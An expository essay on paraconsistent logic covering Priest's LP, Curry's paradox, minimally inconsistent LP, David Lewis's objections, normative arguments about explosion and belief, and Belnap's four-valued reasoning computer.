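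We could remove the second paradox by adding a fourth value, "neither". If p is true only and q is neither, then "q or not q" is neither, so it does not follow from p. The result is the logic of "and", "or" and "not" on which R and E agree. Priest does not add this value because he thinks that whenever a sentence is not true, its negation is true. He also has little reason to want it, since the inference to "q or not q" never leads from truth to falsehood.

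### Curry's paradox

Losing modus ponens for material implication is serious. For example, Priest wants the T-scheme to take us from "A is true" to A, which it cannot do if its "if" is material. We cannot fix this by defining a better conditional from "and", "or" and "not". Beall (2013) reports in *Free of Detachment* that no connective in LP supports modus ponens except trivial ones like "and", where "A and B" gives B without needing A as a further premise. Priest therefore added a separate conditional, drawing on relevance logic.

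Curry's paradox limits which laws this conditional can obey. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then the moon is made of cheese".

1. C is true if and only if, if C is true, then the moon is made of cheese. (The T-scheme.)
2. If C is true, then if C is true, the moon is made of cheese. (From 1.)
3. If C is true, then the moon is made of cheese. (From 2 by contraction: "if A, then if A, B" gives "if A, B".)
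4. C is true. (From 1 and 3 by modus ponens.)
5. The moon is made of cheese. (From 3 and 4 by modus ponens.)

Any other statement could replace the one about the moon, so the argument proves everything without using negation or explosion. Calling C both true and false does not block the argument, because line 5 follows as long as C is true. Priest rejects contraction, so he cannot use the conditional of R. In R's numbered proofs, a reasoner can use the assumption A twice and discharge it once, which is all that contraction requires. Priest must also deny that "if A and (if A, then B), then B" is a law, even though he keeps modus ponens as a rule.

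This weakens one of dialetheism's attractions. Priest argues that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution, and that accepting the contradictions solves the liar and its relatives together. Curry's paradox looks like a relative of the liar, but it needs a different solution. Another version of Curry's paradox replaces the conditional with a claim that an argument is valid, and weakening the conditional does not seem to block it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such versions have led to logics that restrict contraction more widely, so that using a premise twice is not the same as using it once.

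### Contradictions as exceptions

A new conditional does not restore disjunctive syllogism, which people use all the time. Priest's remedy relies on his view that true contradictions are rare, so we may assume that a sentence is not one unless our premises force us to treat it as one. He makes this precise in minimally inconsistent LP. In LP, an inference is valid if the conclusion is at least true on every assignment of values that makes the premises at least true. The new system leaves out such an assignment if another one also makes the premises at least true but gives the value "both" to only some, or none, of the letters that have it in the first.

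For example, let p be the liar sentence, q "the keys are in the drawer" and r "the keys are in the coat". Suppose the premises are p, not-p, not-q and "q or r". In classical logic, everything follows from the first two. In LP, r does not follow, because q might be both true and false while r is false only. In minimally inconsistent LP, r does follow. Only p has to be both true and false for the premises to hold, so we take q to be false only, and "q or r" then requires r to be true.

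If we add q as a premise, q must be both true and false, since not-q is already a premise. Then "q or r" is at least true even if r is false only, so r no longer follows. The contradiction about the drawer blocks the conclusion about the coat, although the contradiction about the liar sentence did not. Logicians call a system *nonmonotonic* if an extra premise can make a conclusion stop following. When the premises are classically consistent, minimally inconsistent LP gives exactly the classical conclusions.

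Priest proved that the extra inferences do not reintroduce triviality. By this result, which he calls Reassurance, if some statement does not follow from a set of premises in LP, then some statement does not follow from them in minimally inconsistent LP either. Beall (2012), in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, objects that this rules out only triviality, which is the worst case. An example is the premise "Either the liar sentence is both true and not true, or Priest is a scrambled egg". A dialetheist thinks this is true because they think its first half is true. But the premise is also true if Priest is a scrambled egg, and we can suppose that without giving any letter the value "both". It therefore follows in minimally inconsistent LP that Priest is a scrambled egg.

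Beall thinks that such cases can arise in practice, when someone is convinced that one of several absurd-looking claims is true but doesn't know which. Applying the system only to theories that contain at least one disjunct of each of their disjunctions would avoid these cases, but it would leave little to infer. LP adds "A or not A" to every theory, so such a theory would already contain either A or its negation, for every A.

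Priest replied that a nonmonotonic logic is like inductive reasoning, which by definition can lead from truth to falsehood. For example, the sun has risen every day so far, but it might not rise tomorrow. Restall (2016), in *On Priest on nonmonotonic and inductive logic*, shows that this is wrong about nonmonotonic logics in general, and that the risk of going from truth to falsehood in minimally inconsistent LP comes from combining the system with dialetheism. Someone who thinks that contradictions are never true can use the system without that risk, since it never excludes a consistent assignment that makes the premises true.

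Priest can still defend the system as a source of reasonable presumptions, because the conclusion about the egg no longer follows once we add the contradiction about the liar sentence as a premise. But on this defence, true premises do not guarantee the conclusion of an ordinary proof that uses disjunctive syllogism.

Beall would rather do without modus ponens. He adopts Gilbert Harman's distinction between logic, which concerns what follows from what, and reasoning, which concerns what to accept or reject. In LP, q does not follow from p and "p materially implies q", but "q, or p and not p" does. A person who accepts the premises and rejects "p and not p" can then accept q. Beall thinks people have been doing this all along when they took themselves to be applying modus ponens. The idea extends to every classically valid inference, because in LP the premises entail that either the conclusion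 holds or some sentence letter in the premises is both true and false.

Priest's logic handles the scrambled egg well, since a dialetheist has no reason to reject the contradiction about the liar sentence and so need not accept the alternative. It also simplifies Curry's paradox. If the conditional is material, C can be both true and false without the moon being made of cheese, because the last step of the argument is invalid. The drawback is that even the simplest proof by modus ponens depends on a judgement from outside logic that a particular premise is not also false.

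### David Lewis's refusal to debate

The American philosopher David Lewis, not to be confused with C. I. Lewis, rejected dialetheism outright. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he wrote, "No truth does have, and no truth could have, a true negation." He said we know this for certain and declined to argue for it. He admitted that this was dogmatic, and that Routley and Priest had called so much into question that he had no undisputed ground from which to defend his position by the usual rules of debate. He thought this was a problem for the demand that philosophers always be ready to defend their claims.

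David Lewis nevertheless wrote to a publisher in support of *In Contradiction*, which ten major publishers had rejected. He predicted that critics would try to refute Priest and end up begging the question. An obvious argument is that if A and not-A were both true, then A would be both true and not true, which is impossible. The last step assumes that contradictions are impossible. Appealing to explosion also begs the question, since anyone who thinks that some but not all contradictions are true already rejects explosion.

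Priest thinks the debate need not end in deadlock, because both sides share standards for judging theories, such as simplicity, explanatory power and fit with the evidence. Consistency is one of these standards, and an inconsistent theory of truth might do better overall. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks consistency matters a great deal but can be outweighed. It will not persuade David Lewis, who thinks nothing could outweigh it, and a dialetheist can at most ask how he came to be so certain.

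A more practical worry is that a dialetheist never has to give up a belief. Faced with a good argument for not-A, a dialetheist who believes A could accept both. The dialetheist can answer that each contradiction needs its own evidence. There is an argument that the liar sentence is both true and not true, but no comparable argument that Brisbane both is and is not in Australia. Terence Parsons raised a related difficulty. If someone asserts A and Priest answers "not A", Priest may not be disagreeing, since he might accept both. Priest replies that rejecting A means refusing to believe it, which is a different act from accepting not-A, since one can accept not-A and still accept A.

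David Lewis also found a use for LP that does not involve true contradictions. He suggested using its three values to classify an ambiguous sentence as true on every reading, false on every reading, or true on some and false on others. Suppose Fred went to the river bank and not to any financial bank. "Fred went to the bank or Fred flew to Mars" is true on one reading, and "Fred did not go to the bank" is true on another. Disjunctive syllogism would then let us conclude that Fred flew to Mars. The truth tables work only if a word can change its meaning within a sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank".

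The usual advice is to remove ambiguities before using logic. David Lewis thought LP might suit a pessimist who doubts that we can always do this, though he had no firm view on whether the pessimist was right. He also considered people with conflicting beliefs, but proposed a different treatment of such cases.

This reading gives someone who rejects dialetheism a reason to use LP, but it does not show that apparent true contradictions are really ambiguities. Dialetheists agree that many are. For example, an elephant is big for a land animal but not for an object in space, and describing this requires no new logic. For the liar sentence, dialetheists can ask for independent evidence that "true" has two senses. They can then construct the sentence "This sentence is not true in either sense", which raises the same problem.

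## Reasoning from inconsistent beliefs

Few people think that contradictions are true, but most have beliefs that contradict one another. In 1971 Robert Meyer based an argument against explosion on this fact. Anyone committed to certain beliefs is also committed to what they entail, so if a contradiction entails every statement, people with contradictory beliefs are committed to every statement. Meyer called this "downright odd, silly and ridiculous" (quoted in Tajer, *El rol normativo de la paraconsistencia*). His argument does not require any contradiction to be true, so people who reject dialetheism can use it.

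The preface paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites in support of paraconsistent logic, makes it hard to defend explosion on the grounds that contradictory beliefs are always irrational and so their absurd consequences are no surprise. An author researches a book carefully and believes every claim in it. She also knows that long books always contain mistakes, so she believes that at least one of her claims is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but each of them is reasonable. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5 per cent. To make her beliefs consistent, she would have to give up a claim that is probably true or believe that her book has no mistakes when it probably does.

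People can also have inconsistent beliefs without knowing it. Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, gives the example of the German logician Gottlob Frege, who, without being irrational, believed the axioms of his own system until Bertrand Russell wrote to him that one of them led to a contradiction.

### From entailment to belief

Gilbert Harman replies to arguments like Meyer's that entailment is not a rule for changing one's mind. Suppose a woman believes that every shop on her street opens on Sundays and that the bakery is on her street. These beliefs entail that the bakery opens on Sundays. If she goes there on a Sunday and finds it shut, she should give up one of those two beliefs, not conclude that it is open. Harman also pointed out that nobody could believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A person who accepts the axioms of arithmetic does nothing wrong by failing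 to believe theorems they have never considered.

Meyer's argument therefore needs a bridge principle, a rule that links what a person's beliefs entail to what the person ought to believe or has reason to believe. Branden Fitelson conjectured in 2008 that no plausible bridge principle could support an argument of this kind. Steinberger (2016), in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*, examined the candidate principles and concluded that Fitelson was right.

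The simplest candidate, that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail, is false whether or not explosion is valid. It implies that the woman outside the bakery ought to believe that it is open. John Broome added that, since every statement entails itself, the principle also implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed the belief. If explosion is valid, it follows from the principle that the book's author ought to believe that the moon is made of cheese. But we have to reject the principle anyway, so this absurd consequence is no evidence against explosion.

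A better candidate is that one ought not to believe the premises of a valid argument while disbelieving its conclusion. The woman can comply by giving up a premise. Similarly, someone who believes p and not-p, and disbelieves that the moon is made of cheese, can comply by giving up p or not-p. Nobody has to believe that the moon is made of cheese, so explosion seems harmless.

The preface writer is a harder case, because she has good reason to keep all her beliefs. If she keeps them and explosion is valid, she can comply with the principle only by ceasing to disbelieve anything. But she violates it even if explosion is invalid, because her claims together entail that the whole book is correct, and she disbelieves that. So the preface paradox is a problem for the principle itself, and rejecting explosion would not solve it.

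Tajer answers Steinberger by returning to Meyer's word "committed". People take on some commitments because of others, so someone who believes p and not-p is committed to what follows from them until they give one of them up. Merely being able to give one up doesn't end the commitment. This is a fair reading of Meyer, but a defender of explosion can accept that such a person is committed to everything. In a debate, we point out that an opponent is committed to something absurd to make them give up a premise, not to make them believe the absurdity. This defence works less well for the author, who has no premise she ought to give up.

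### Reasons that nobody can use

Most of the recent debate concerns the weaker principle that anyone who believes the premises of a valid argument has some reason to believe its conclusion. Other reasons may outweigh this one, so the principle avoids both Harman's and Broome's objections. Steinberger thought it was also too weak to cause trouble for explosion. Having a slight reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese is much less alarming than being obliged to believe it.

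Pinder (2017) disagrees in *A normative argument against explosion*. In his example, Sandy has double-booked herself without realising it, and believes both that she is going to the theatre on Monday night and that she is not. She has no interest in Icelandic history and no evidence about whether Sveinn Björnsson was once president of Iceland. If explosion is valid, her beliefs about Monday entail that he was, so by the weaker principle she has some reason to believe it.

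Pinder thinks she has no reason at all. The same beliefs about Monday would give her an equally good reason to believe that Björnsson was never president. These two reasons would always cancel out, so they could never affect what she ought to think, and it is simpler to say that neither exists. Pinder presents this argument as a sketch rather than a proof, and notes that a dialetheist cannot use it because it assumes that a reason to believe not-A is automatically a reason not to believe A.

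Pinder defends the principle itself by arguing that people are entitled to treat their beliefs as evidence, and that evidence gives them reason to believe what it entails. The second premise is convincing, because courts and scientists treat evidence as a reason to believe things it merely supports, and it would be strange if it gave no reason to believe what it entails. The first premise is more doubtful. Sgaravatti points out that, since every belief entails itself, Pinder's principle gives every belief something in its favour just because somebody holds it. Few philosophers accept this. Harman did, but he denied that people have reason to believe everything that follows from what they have reason to believe. Pinder's principle requires both claims, and Sgaravatti knows of nobody who has explicitly defended both.

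Caret (2021) argues instead from how competent people reason. A standard example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy. The theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must radiate. Physicists did not infer every possible statement about electrons from this contradiction. Caret thinks the best explanation of such restraint is that explosion is invalid.

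Sgaravatti has another explanation. To infer a conclusion properly, a person must respond to the form of the argument. Anyone able to infer by explosion that Björnsson was president can therefore see that they could equally have inferred from the same premises that he was not. The inference gives them no support for the belief, and even if the belief were true, it would not be knowledge, because they could just as easily have inferred something false. So sensible people will not form beliefs this way even if explosion is valid. If contradictory beliefs do give people reasons to believe everything, Sgaravatti calls these reasons "inert", because they disappear as soon as anyone tries to use them.

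This is a good answer to Caret, since it explains the physicists' restraint without changing logic. Sgaravatti adds that rejecting explosion might not fully explain that restraint, because most paraconsistent logicians allow classical reasoning about consistent situations, and people can have contradictory beliefs about those too. The answer is less decisive against Pinder. Sgaravatti agrees that it is awkward to posit reasons that have no effect, but replies that Pinder's own principle already requires some. Under that principle, for example, people have reasons to believe consequences of their beliefs that are too complex for any human to grasp.

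Sgaravatti would prefer to drop Pinder's principle. He suggests that a defender of explosion could say instead that people have some reason to believe whatever follows from any *consistent* selection of their beliefs. Sandy's two beliefs about Monday are not a consistent selection, so they no longer give her a reason to believe anything about Iceland.

A version of C. I. Lewis's 1932 argument shows that this needs a further restriction. "Sandy is not going to the theatre" entails "Sandy is not going to the theatre, or Björnsson was president". Suppose Sandy comes to believe this disjunction. It is consistent with her belief that she *is* going, and together they entail that Björnsson was president. Alan Turing made a similar point when Ludwig Wittgenstein advised people not to draw conclusions from a contradiction. Turing replied that one could get any conclusion one liked without going through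 the contradiction. Sgaravatti concedes that Turing was technically right. A defender of Sgaravatti's principle could apply it only to beliefs that Sandy did not infer from other beliefs, but would then have to keep track of where her beliefs came from.

Sgaravatti's account of inert reasons is about forming new beliefs. He thinks a defender of explosion can still use explosion to work out what follows from a supposition. That could mislead an artificial agent that chooses between actions by proving what would happen if it took each one. If the agent has already proved that it will not press a button, supposing that it does leads to a contradiction, and every outcome follows. Relevance logic would block this derivation, but it would not show what pressing the button would do.

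### Belnap's computer

People can stop when they notice that their premises would support any conclusion, but a program that applies rules of inference mechanically will continue. In two 1977 papers, Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions by reasoning from information people give it. Operators make mistakes and sources disagree, so some of the information will probably conflict. Removing contradictions helps, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that no general procedure can find them all. If the computer uses classical logic, one undetected contradiction about somebody's address lets it give any answer to any question.

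Belnap proposed that the computer give each basic statement one of four values, depending on what its sources have said:

- *told true*: at least one source has affirmed the statement and none has denied it
- *told false*: at least one source has denied it and none has affirmed it
- *both*: sources have affirmed it and denied it
- *neither*: no source has said anything about it.

The resulting logic adds the value "neither" to LP. R and E agree on this logic for statements without "implies". Omori and Wansing (2019) write in *New Essays on Belnap-Dunn Logic* that Timothy Smiley had already noticed that four values were enough to characterise it, but he gave them no intuitive meaning. As in LP, a conclusion follows if it is at least told true whenever all the premises are.

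Disjunctive syllogism fails here, as in LP, because p can hold alongside not-p, so "p or q" and not-p can both hold without q. A student once made this point to J. Michael Dunn, who used to explain the last step of the 1932 argument in class by saying that one of p and q is true, and that not-p shows it isn't p. The student called out that p was the true one.

The value "both" means only that the sources conflict, so Belnap's proposal does not require true contradictions. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, reads "neither" differently, as "not known yet", and obtains different logics. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a computer of Belnap's kind that uses a related logic and consults a language model about individual statements. They tested it on 228 statements about the safety of medicines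 and 712 inferred from them. It found 92 contradictions, some involving the false conclusion that opioids are not addictive, but the contradictions did not spread to the other statements.

### David Lewis's divided beliefs

David Lewis noted that Belnap had not suggested that people deal with contradictions the way the computer does. Lewis thought that people divide their beliefs into parts and do not use all the parts at once. For example, he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so these beliefs could not all be true.

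On his account, one part of his beliefs included the street's direction, another included the railway's direction, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Each part was consistent, and he used different parts in different situations. Something counted as true according to his beliefs if it was true according to at least one part. He therefore believed each of the three statements but never their conjunction. When he put the parts together, he changed his mind and concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest.

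On this account, the one-premise form of explosion is harmless. "A and not-A" entails everything, but it is not true according to any consistent part. The two-premise form can fail because A may belong to one part and not-A to another. The inference from A and B to "A and B" can fail for the same reason, as it does in Jaśkowski's logic of discussions, even though its premises are plainly relevant to its conclusion. David Lewis concluded that relevance has nothing to do with how dividing beliefs keeps a contradiction from spreading. He was inclined to think that people reason classically within each part, but admitted that this view needed some defense.

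### One store of records

We can compare these approaches by applying them to a store of four records: p, not-p, q, and "not q or r". Let p be "The office is in Leeds", q "Ben has a key" and r "Ben can open the safe". Let s be "It is snowing in Oslo", which is unrelated to the records. One way to divide the store is into its largest consistent parts. There are two, and both contain q and "not q or r", but one also contains p and the other not-p.

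| Statement | Classical logic | Four-valued logic | Largest consistent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes |
| not-p | yes | yes | yes |
| p and not p | yes | yes | no |
| r | yes | no | yes |
| s | yes | no | no |

Classical logic makes the store useless, because every statement follows from it. In four-valued logic, s does not follow, but neither does r, although the dispute about the office has nothing to do with Ben's key. As in LP, modus ponens fails for "not q or r", because q might be both told true and told false while r is told false only.

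Four-valued logic returns "either r, or both q and not q". An operator can then follow Beall's recommendation and accept r after checking that no source has denied q. The default version of Priest's LP returns both r and "p and not p" without needing this check.

Dividing the store gives r immediately, since r follows from each part. It does not return "p and not p", but this matters little because separate queries about p and not-p still reveal the conflict. A more serious problem is that an answer can depend on a disputed record. Suppose we add "The office is not in Leeds, or the rent is low". The part that contains p now implies that the rent is low, although another source has denied p. Four-valued logic does not return this conclusion. Accepting only what follows from every part would keep r and exclude the claim about rent, but it would also exclude p and not-p, even though both are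 in the store.

Saving conclusions also causes a problem when the computer divides its records into consistent parts. The part that contains p implies "p or s". If the computer saves "p or s" as a new record, that record can be placed in a consistent part with not-p, and s follows. Turing raised this difficulty, and to avoid it the computer must track which records each conclusion came from. With four-valued logic, the computer can save any conclusion safely, because saving it adds nothing that did not already follow. The computer also doesn't have to find the contradictions first, whereas dividing a large store into consistent parts requires testing which records are consistent with one another.

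Neither method represents the book's author well. In four-valued logic, her 300 claims entail their conjunction, which she disbelieves. Dividing her beliefs into the largest consistent parts gives the same result, because the claims are consistent with one another and so form a single part. Smaller parts, such as one for each chapter, would avoid this, but then she could not combine claims from different chapters to draw conclusions.
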